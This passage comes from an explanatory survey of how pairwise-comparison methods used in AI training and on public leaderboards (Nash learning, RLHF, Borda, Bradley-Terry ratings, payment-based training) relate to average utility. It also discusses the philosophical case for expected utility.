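Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose the worst possible response over the best one in 1% of comparisons. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a D of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

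When β is large, D is close to β/2, so more reliable judges give a weaker guarantee, and perfectly reliable judges give none. The example of the medical error and the spelling mistakes shows the same effect. But when β is small, every win rate is close to one half, so a developer needs more comparisons to tell which responses win more often.

### A population in which every comparison is a tie

No method can guarantee a distortion below D when each person makes only one comparison and there are many options. Gölz and colleagues prove this using a population like the one above but with more options.

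Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 options, one of which is special. About 20% of people value the special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 80% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. Each option then beats each other option half the time, so the data would look the same whichever option was special.

A method can therefore do no better than guess, with a 1% chance of finding the special option. Guessing gives an average utility of about 0.081, compared with 0.199 for the special option, a ratio of 2.45. The ratio approaches D, or 2.53, as the number of options grows and the majority's preference weakens, with the minority shrinking to keep every comparison tied.

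If each person makes several comparisons, the special option is easier to find because the same people keep choosing it. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that chooses a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to each of the others, with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of options. They make the majority's preference very slightly stronger, so that the special option becomes a Condorcet loser. Borda and maximal lotteries both reject it, so extra comparisons help only if a method uses the connection between one person's answers.

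### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning maximizes the chance of winning, yet it has the best possible worst-case guarantee of average utility in this model. At equilibrium, its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, even if nobody can tell which one that is. The inequality for two options is linear, so it also holds for two policies. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 1/D of the highest.

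The proof does not depend on how the developer chose the comparison pairs. It also holds under a KL limit, which caps how far the policy may move from the reference policy, as long as the policy is measured against the best policy under the same cap.

With a KL penalty instead of a cap, the guarantee covers only policies that are no further from the reference than the trained one, so it is weak when the penalty is large. A method that returned the reference policy unchanged would meet this guarantee perfectly, since no other policy has zero divergence. Gölz and colleagues therefore fix the cap in advance when they define distortion.

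### Borda and RLHF without a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the option with the highest Borda score. This option may lose to the best option in a direct comparison, so Gölz and colleagues compare both with the pool. The Borda winner beats the pool at least half the time, so its average utility is at least 1/D of the pool's. The best option's Borda score is no higher than the winner's, which limits how far the best option's average utility can exceed the pool's. These two bounds together give a distortion of at most D².

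They also prove a lower bound, so the exact worst case lies between two known values.

| β | Nash learning | Borda and RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

For large β, the lower value grows like β and the upper one like β²/4. The lower bound comes from populations such as this one, again with β = 5.

| Share of people | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
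|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 91.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average utility | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.019 |

Suppose y makes up 99.9% of the pool. The Borda scores then depend almost entirely on how often each option beats y. Option z beats y 50.01% of the time, while x loses to y by an even smaller margin, so z has the highest score. But x has about 3.5 times the average utility of z and beats it 52% of the time. The example is fragile, since Borda chooses x if y's share falls to 99%.

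The Borda bounds also apply to leaderboards that rank language models with a Bradley-Terry fit, if the two models in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

### RLHF with a KL limit

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. *The Sign Estimator* notes that without a KL penalty, two reward functions that rank responses in the same order produce the same policies, so only the top of the ranking matters. Under a KL limit, the policy may be unable to reach the best response, and errors lower in the ranking become important. Gölz and colleagues use this to build an example with three options, a, b and c. Here is a version with β = 5.

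| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Win rate against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

If c makes up 99% of the pool and a and b share the rest, nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. The majority rarely chooses either over c, so its mild preference for a over b hardly affects the data. The minority almost always chooses b over c, which is enough to give b a higher win rate than a. The reward model therefore ranks c first, b second and a last, although people prefer a to b 71% of the time in direct comparisons.

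Now suppose that the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. A KL limit of log 2, or about 0.69, lets training move all the probability to a or all of it to b, but not make c common. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b, which gives an average utility of 0.03. Moving it to a would have given 0.194, about 6.5 times as much. Nash learning would favour a, because most people prefer a to b.

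The ratio grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, a is worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of 0.045% is enough to put b ahead, and the ratio is about 220. Direct preference optimization has the same solution as RLHF in this model, so it has the same problem. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, for instance because a developer compares certain pairs much more often than others, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any β, but the bound for Nash learning does not change.

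However, the example is extreme. The reference policy must give c with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³³ to keep c below 1% under every policy within the limit, yet c makes up 99% of the comparison pool. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch between the reference policy and the comparison pool, not disagreement alone, causes the exponential loss.

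Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training the policy. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the method's distortion is of order β, the same as for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. If they come from a different distribution, the distortion is of order β × B in a representative range of KL penalties, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to that under the reference policy.

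This answers much of the argument against RLHF, at least for developers who collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's responses are less protected from losing average utility.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy can have high average utility across the whole population and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to groups such as age bands. They assume the system knows which groups each user belongs to and can give different users different responses.

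If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of memberships, and training a policy for each would spread the data too thinly. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback, instead keeps one lottery over responses and one weight for each group. For each new user, it works as follows:

1. Mix the lotteries of the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
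2. Show the user one response from this mixture and another chosen at random from the rest, and record the winner.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards the winner and away from the loser. Raise the group's weight if its lottery seems to do better than the mixture, and lower it otherwise.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, no fixed lottery within the KL limit can beat it by more than a tiny margin in any group, so the bound D applies to every group at once. Each group's result is measured against the best single lottery for that group. The required number of users grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, although small groups need a larger total sample.

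Brodkey and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for groups whose members mostly agree. They measure disagreement by how much average utility would rise if each person received their own favourite response instead of the group's best lottery. The loss is at most D − 1 times this gap, apart from sampling error. For example, if β = 5 and average utility is 0.80 under the best lottery and 0.85 under individual favourites, the loss is at most 1.53 × 0.05, or about 0.08. The group therefore gets at least 90% of the best lottery's utility, compared with the general guarantee of 39%. The proof also covers ordinary Nash learning if the group is the whole population.

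The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They used six overlapping groups. One included everyone, and the other five were selected by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. They then measured average utility on ratings not used for training.

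In a parallel test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion in whichever group did worst.

| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, equal probabilities | 1.12 | 1.74 |

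The gain comes mostly from treating groups differently, since the same algorithm with a single group does little better than Nash learning. On the coffee data, both policies that ignore groups raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several subgroups, so their worst-group results are worse than the untrained policy's. Adding Bradley-Terry noise with β = 4 gave similar coffee figures, at 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning.

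Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and this choice may have favoured the method. They call both studies exploratory.

### What richer answers reveal

If each person made many comparisons, a developer could estimate everyone's utilities separately, apart from an arbitrary zero point, and find the option with the highest average. In the tied population with 100 options, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the special option, which one comparison per person cannot do. Suppose each person compares the special option with two others, and the noise in the two answers is independent. Someone who chooses it once has a 62% chance of choosing it again, because the first choice doubles the chance that this person belongs to the minority that loves it, from 20% to 40%. For any other option, the chance of being chosen again is 50%.

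Halpern and colleagues describe general results of this kind from two papers, one by Chidambaram and others and one by Ge and others. Both papers assume that utilities depend linearly on known features of the responses. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. A developer could then maximize average utility or choose a different goal, such as the product of people's utilities, which favours options acceptable to everyone.

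Evaluators could also see three responses and pick the best. In the tied population, if choices among three follow the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the special option wins 38% of the time rather than the 33% of an even split. This happens because the majority divides its votes between two options it likes equally, while the minority does not. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that best-of-three choices identify preferences almost completely under suitable conditions.

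Response times could provide similar information without extra questions. Psychologists often describe choice with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary in favour of one option. Evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is large, so strong preferences usually produce quick answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover the population's average preference from choices and response times, even when the labelers are anonymous and have different preferences.

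The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If cautious people take longer over every choice, they may seem to care less than they do. Response times also depend on how long the texts are and how fast people read. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, although collecting them would require little extra equipment. Asking people how much they would pay for a better response measures the strength of their preference more directly, but adds a question.

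### The assumptions behind the bounds

Distortion measures the loss in the worst possible population, and the actual population may be very different. In the coffee study, simulated people always chose the coffee they rated higher, so the theory gave no guarantee. Yet even the group that fared worst under Nash learning got 78% of the utility of its best lottery. The loss in the lunch example is also well below the worst case. If the seven colleagues follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, dividing their utilities by 20 to fit the range from 0 to 1 raises β to 20 and D to 10. Nash learning chooses the pizzeria, but the vegan café's average utility is only 1.75 times as high. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* also predicts a moderate loss from RLHF unless the mismatch in responses is extreme.

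A method with a better worst case can still do worse on average. In Weber's model of random utilities, Borda gives the highest expected average utility of any rule based on rankings, although its worst case is worse than that of maximal lotteries. Choosing between the two for a real population requires evidence about how people's utilities vary. The theory also treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover tradeoffs in which a model gets better on some prompts and worse on others.

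A ratio of utilities also depends on where the utility scale puts zero. In the tied population, raising everyone's utility for every option by 1 would change no choices and leave the loss at 0.12, but the ratio between the special option and the others would fall from 2.48 to 1.11. Distortion is easiest to interpret when zero has a clear meaning, such as the utility of a useless response.

The assumption that everyone has the same β matters most, because it makes utilities comparable between people. Only the product of β and the difference in utility affects a person's choices, so someone with a β of 5 and a difference of 1 behaves like someone with a β of 10 and a difference of 0.5. If the minority in the tied population were like the second person, more careful judges with smaller differences in utility, their favourite's average utility would be 0.099 instead of 0.199, only 1.24 times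 that of the other options. We could not tell which description was right, even with unlimited comparisons from every person.

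## Evidence from language-model training and leaderboards

Training experiments and the votes behind public leaderboards give some evidence of how much expected utility real systems lose when they are judged by pairwise wins. They also cover tradeoffs between prompts, which the distortion bounds leave out.

### One evaluator, many prompts

In the earlier example of the medical error, better spelling and style on two prompts outweighed a vital correction on a third. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always avoid this mistake if its data show only which response to each prompt is better.

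The proof uses two models and two prompts, where the first model answers prompt 1 better and the second answers prompt 2 better. Two developers agree about both comparisons, but one cares mostly about prompt 1 and the other mostly about prompt 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any method must recommend the same model to both, which is the wrong choice for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

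The theorem assumes that evaluators always pick the better response, so it doesn't cover noisy choices, which carry some information about the size of each improvement. Neither the theorem nor the earlier training run shows how common the mistakes are. The loss rose on 27% of prompts in that run, but some of those trades may have been worthwhile.

### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum measured the size of improvements by asking five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. The extra question made each comparison take roughly 6% to 10% longer. In one pair, a full answer about data structures got a value of 6.34 over a reply containing only a spreadsheet error message. In another, a more formal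 definition of "nuclear family" got 0.13 over a less formal one.

They then changed direct preference optimization to use the payments. Let w be the payment for moving from response y to response y′, let π be the policy in training and let μ be the reference policy. The new method minimizes the average of

(λ log[π(y′)/μ(y′)] − λ log[π(y)/μ(y)] − w)².

The ordinary method only raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. This method also sets a target for how far to raise it, with higher targets for more valuable improvements.

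The most direct test used choices small enough for a labeler to judge whole. In each case, two sets of three answers stood in for two models. Labelers compared the answers prompt by prompt, stated their payments, and then said which complete set they preferred. Training on payments picked a set that the labeler considered at least as good as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Labelers were indifferent in 12 of these and preferred the payment method's choice in 32 of the other 36.

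Counting wins was therefore usually good enough for these labelers, but it led to some avoidable mistakes. The test may overstate how well the payments perform, because people who have just priced each answer may add up those prices when they compare the sets.

A second experiment used simulated preferences, with a reward model supplying the true utilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the exact differences in utility reached an average reward 50% higher than one trained only on which response won each comparison. It scored higher after 2,000 training steps than the other model did after 14,000. This result shows the benefit of training on utility differences when they are known exactly, but human payments measure them imperfectly.

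The third experiment used the real payments.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
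| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two models had similar overall accuracy, but the one trained on payments was more accurate when more was at stake. This is the pattern to expect if the two objectives differ in practice. However, the differences are small, and both models' unweighted accuracy was close to chance. The 55% relative gain on Arena-Hard is only 2.1 percentage points.

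### Is a stated payment a utility?

Unlike star ratings, amounts of money have meaningful ratios, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1. But a payment measures utility only if each extra dollar matters equally to the person paying. Whitfill and Slocum assume this, which is reasonable for small sums but less so for a correction that could save a life, where the person's wealth limits how much they can offer.

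The labelers never actually paid anything, and people often overstate what they would pay in hypothetical questions. This would be harmless if everyone exaggerated every payment by the same proportion, but it would distort the training if they exaggerated more for answers that seem important or virtuous. The labelers were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they may not have known what a correction was worth to the person who asked.

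Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's payments by the standard deviation of those payments so that rich labelers don't dominate. This also removes real differences in how much people have at stake. If one person gains ten times as much as another from every improvement, both still have the same influence. That does no harm when a single evaluator weighs one prompt against another, but it means the scaled payments can't settle cases like the Pell Grant.

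Whitfill and Slocum report that training on payments instead of comparisons cut the squared error in predicting held-out payments by 55.92%, which they present as evidence that payments contain new information. Some of that improvement follows from the setup, because training on payments directly minimizes this error, while comparisons don't include the scale of the payments. They also find that the payments cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, not how values vary across pairs.

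Asking people about particular responses seems better than asking what they value in general. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that people's stated priorities were poor predictors of which features, such as length and formatting, they rewarded in their ratings. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11.

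### When training misses its target

A better objective helps only if training can optimize it. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, a single judge model labelled the training data and decided the final comparisons, so disagreement between evaluators could not affect the results. Methods that directly optimized some form of win rate still did much worse than theory predicts. Of the 72 combinations of dataset, objective, penalty strength and preference estimate, 19 produced a model that lost to its starting model more often than it won. The best trained model won 70% of comparisons against its starting model, and the worst won 34%.

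Better information about the judge did not reliably raise win rates. On the Anthropic data, training with the logit objective and an ordinary reward model gave win rates from 55% to 70%. Replacing the reward model with the judge gave 42% to 55%. Final win rates were significantly related to how far the training loss had fallen (p = 0.00008), but not to the strength of the KL penalty (p = 0.13) or the method of estimating preferences (p = 0.97).

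A cruder method, fine-tuning a model only on the winning responses, came closer to its predicted result. The fine-tuned model's win rate over the original should be one half plus twice the variance of the responses' average win probabilities. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the predicted win rate is two-thirds, the same as for best-of-2 sampling. The experiments matched these predictions well. Although its maximum win rate is low, the method is easy to optimize.

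Direct preference optimization falls between the two. Its loss depends on a fixed set of response pairs, so a model can learn to rank the responses within those pairs better while giving more probability to bad responses outside the set. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a model by win rate rather than loss.

For a developer working at this scale, the choice of objective therefore matters less than whether the training run succeeds. Poor optimization can hide differences between objectives, so the choice may matter more as training methods improve and policies get closer to what each objective rewards.

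### How votes become ratings

Public leaderboards apply the same win-counting to finished models. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings and counts only votes cast before the models' names appear.

The site first used online Elo ratings, which change after every contest by a multiple of the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. Recent votes therefore count more than old ones, and the order of the votes affects the ratings. The site later switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that started the site, attributes the switch to the fit's precise confidence intervals and more stable ratings.

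For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. The ratings still use the chess scale, on which a 24-point lead means that the first model should beat the seventh about 53% of the time. That lead could reflect a slight improvement on many prompts or a large one on a few, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

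Small gaps like these depend on the mix of prompts people submit. Suppose one model wins 60% of comparisons on coding prompts and loses 60% on writing prompts. If 55% of the prompts are about coding, it wins 51% overall and leads by 7 rating points. If 45% are about coding, it wins 49% and trails by 7. With both models unchanged, the different mix of prompts shifts the gap by 14 points, which is the gap between first and third place.

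A model's score also depends on its opponents, because a Bradley-Terry fit gives higher scores to models with a high average win rate against the pool. Arena retires some models when a newer version appears or when cheaper models are strictly better, and it shows new and leading models more often. It reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but the choice of models in the pool still affects them whenever the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings predicted held-out win rates accurately only when each model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, was the most consistent.

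Companies can also test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena and publish only one. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, usually more. With 1,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of a model's score is about 11 points, so the luckiest of five equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release, which removes this inflation. But the company has still picked the variant that wins the most votes, which is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models.

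### Voters who disagree

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied how much the winner depends on who votes. They grouped 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models by the language of the prompt. English prompts accounted for 71% of the votes, and Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts for the rest.

The chance that two randomly drawn language groups prefer opposite models was between 42% and 47% for the five model pairs with the most disagreement. The pair with the highest chance was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, where English users preferred Opus while the other three groups preferred Flash.

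The evidence for these reversals is limited. The comparison of Flash and Opus had 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese, so a few votes could change a group's majority. The five pairs are also the most extreme of 253. The measure uses only the direction of each majority, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

A maximal lottery on the pooled votes always chooses Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust version that protects smaller groups. The developer sets the share of voting weight that could move between groups, and a linear program finds the lottery with the best worst-case win rate over all such shifts. With a share of zero, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. With a share of one, it protects whichever group does worst.

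For example, suppose 70% of users write in English and prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, while the other 30% write in Polish and prefer B 70% of the time. A wins 51% of all comparisons, so the maximal lottery always chooses A, even though A wins only 30% of the time among users who write in Polish. The fully robust lottery chooses A one-third of the time and B two-thirds. Against either model, it wins at least 43% of the time in each group, and it wins 49% of the time against A overall.

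On the Arena data, the fully robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Greater robustness raised the win rate of the worst-off group on held-out votes and slightly lowered it for the best-off groups. It also reduced overfitting. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used to fit it, compared with about 2 points for the robust lottery. Votes from the HUMAINE project, which Khalaf and colleagues grouped by ethnicity, showed a similar improvement for the worst-off groups.

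Robust lotteries are still based on wins, so they limit how often a group loses but not how much it loses. A group with a mild preference for a writing style gets the same protection as one that needs correct medical advice. When groups are easy to identify, for example by the language of the prompt, a developer can give each group the model it prefers instead of using a lottery.

### Wins beside accuracy and ratings

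The most detailed comparison of votes with another measure of quality is in Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They analysed 128,317 Arena votes on 105 models and had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. Then they estimated how accuracy, length, formatting and other features affect the vote.

A typical voter picks a perfect answer over an otherwise identical one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time. By these estimates, an answer with a score of 7 would beat a perfect one about 52% of the time if it were one standard deviation longer.

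Votes respond to the severity of errors. The same voter picks a perfect answer over one with a score of 3 about 79% of the time, and over one with a score of 1 about 95% of the time. A fall from 10 to 1 lowers fitted utility ten times as much as a fall from 10 to 7, but the perfect answer's win probability exceeds one half by only about six times as much. A win count therefore gives severe errors roughly 60% of the relative weight that the voters' choices imply. The fitted utilities include only what voters notice, so a dangerous error that looks convincing may have very little effect on either measure.

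Votes can also split evenly when individual voters have strong preferences. The average voter is nearly indifferent to whether an answer contains a link. But a voter whose preference for links is one standard deviation above average picks the answer with the link 81% of the time, compared with 17% for a voter one standard deviation below.

Fradkin and colleagues also simulated systems that choose the best of ten answers for each user. They compared them with always using one answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average utility of the ten models studied.

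| What the system knows | Answers to choose from | Average utility gain (log odds) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One from each of ten models | 0.25 | 54% |
| Prompt | Ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 56% |
| Prompt and user's tastes | Ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 61% |
| Prompt and user's tastes | One from each of ten models | 0.81 | 65% |

The four systems rank in the same order by wins and by average utility. This is some evidence that the objectives often agree, but the design makes agreement likely. The systems with access to the user's tastes never choose an answer that the user values less than Gemini's, so they have no rare large losses that a win rate would understate.

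Other studies that compare wins with ratings or test scores give mixed results. *DARC* (2026), a study of how to choose responses when people disagree, scored the same human ratings as numbers and as wins, ties and losses against a baseline, and its main conclusions held either way. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025), however, the model with the best benchmark results was not the one people preferred to talk to. Fradkin and colleagues found only a weak association between votes and benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy and style, ten more points on an index of benchmark scores was associated with a persistent advantage equivalent to a 53% win rate.

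For its leaderboard of agents, which carry out tasks such as software engineering and financial analysis, Arena tracks other signals instead of pairwise votes. These include task success, users' comments, recovery from tool errors and hallucinated tool use. They measure whether the work got done, but a success rate still gives a trivial task the same weight as a vital one.

### Errors that come from the judge

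The gap between wins and utility remains even if every vote is correct, so it is a separate problem from biased or careless judges naming the wrong winner. The test with 401 pairs of answer sets is good evidence of the gap because the same people supplied the comparisons, the payments and the final choice.

Much of the evidence against pairwise judging by AI models concerns flaws in the judges. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges pick their own responses 70% more often than humans pick them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing responses average scores less than 0.4 points apart on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare the responses, the models still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. Asking for scores instead may not fix this. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*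 (2026) found no significant difference between scores and comparisons in how well AI judges agreed with people, partly because many models gave every response the same score.

The preference for long answers is harder to classify, because it is part of people's utility if they want the extra detail but a bias if length only makes an answer look more thorough. LMSYS (2024) introduced an adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. On difficult prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place. The adjustment removes a misleading cue for some voters and a real benefit for others. It also doesn't account for the tastes of the 9% of users who, Fradkin and colleagues estimate, prefer shorter answers.

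Comparing two answers can also make ratings more accurate. *MENLO* (2025) tested AI judges on responses in 47 languages, using a detailed five-point scale. Judges that graded each of two responses shown together were up to 18% more accurate at identifying the one people preferred than judges that graded responses one at a time. A developer can therefore show answers side by side and still record how far apart their scores are.

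## Which objective better reflects what people want

Even if developers recorded how much better one answer is than another, they would still have to decide whether those amounts should count. Supporters of expected utility think the amounts should count, based on one theorem about how a person should choose under risk and another about how to combine many people's interests. Supporters of counting wins appeal to fairness between people and to the limits of what can be learned from comparisons.

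### One person's choices under risk

The book *Money-Pump Arguments* lists four axioms that together imply expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy axioms like these acts as if they were maximizing the average of some utility function, which those preferences determine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If they value Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, its utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

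Some philosophers doubt the completeness axiom because a person may be unable to compare very different goods, such as teaching two more people to read and helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Richard Jeffrey replied that gaps in a person's preferences are acceptable if the person could fill them without violating the other axioms. Comparison data don't show these gaps, because a judge who must pick a winner will pick one even without a preference, and this affects both objectives equally.

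Unlike expected utility, win probability can produce preferences that go in circles, which violates transitivity. Larry Temkin argues that such circles can be reasonable when different features matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, because the desirability of a fully described car doesn't depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer gets, the description should include that change. His reply also applies to the portfolio contest, where beating the safe portfolio and beating the long shot are different outcomes.

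The money pump supports Broome's side. A person who looks ahead can avoid the simple version, but *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version in which even that person pays a fee to keep what they already have, because refusing would lead to something they like less.

Independence, the rule that mixing in the same third lottery never changes which of two lotteries is better, is the assumption that describes behaviour least accurately. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair adds the same 75% chance of getting nothing to both options in the first pair, so no utility function fits both choices.

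Defenders reply that the axiom is a standard for good choices, which people often fail to meet. Suppose a first draw leaves a person with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise lets them choose between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. Before the draw, someone with the common preferences plans to gamble. If they get to choose, they want the sure amount instead, even though they had already planned for that outcome of the draw.

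Win probability doesn't fit these choices either. In the first pair, the gamble wins 80% of the time and loses 20%. In the second pair, with independent draws, each lottery wins 20% of the time and the rest are ties. Adding the chance of nothing therefore makes the gamble less attractive to a win maximizer, but it made the gamble more attractive to most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects.

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting for a modest gain. Some people reject this for catastrophes, although most accept a tiny risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives full money pumps for the other three axioms but only something close to one for continuity. Rejecting continuity wouldn't help the case for maximizing win probability, though, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is infinitely bad has even more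 reason to object to a rule that counts it as one loss.

### From each person's utility to the average

The economist John Harsanyi extended this theory from individuals to groups in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three premises of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
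2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities. By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on those expected utilities. If a coin flip decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and overall value must be halfway as well. The same holds for every other mixing proportion, and only a weighted sum, plus a constant, has this property.

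Harsanyi also imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. This observer's expected utility equals society's average utility. John Rawls thought that people in this situation would instead make the worst-off as well off as possible. An observer who chose the option more likely to be better for them would side with the majority, because an option that 60% of people prefer has a 60% chance of being better for the observer. The thought experiment therefore can't settle which objective is better without a view about risk.

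Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose two people need the only dose of a medicine. Giving it to either is equally good, but flipping a coin seems better than handing it to one of them. Independence rules out that preference for the coin flip. A utilitarian can reply that unfair treatment is itself a harm and belongs in the description of the outcome.

The third premise troubles people who value equality. Suppose one coin flip gives two people a utility of either 1 each or 0 each, while another decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person has the same prospects in both flips, so the premise treats the flips as equally good. Many egalitarians prefer the first because it never leaves one person better off than the other. An objection to their view is that neither person has a reason of their own to give up anything to get the first flip instead of the second.

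Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, since a utility function built from choices between lotteries might not measure well-being. Suppose two people can have well-being of 100 and 0, or 36 each. If each person chooses between lotteries by maximizing the expected square root of their well-being, their utilities are 10 and 0 in the first case and 6 each in the second. The equal split therefore has higher total utility (12 against 10) but lower total well-being (72 against 100).

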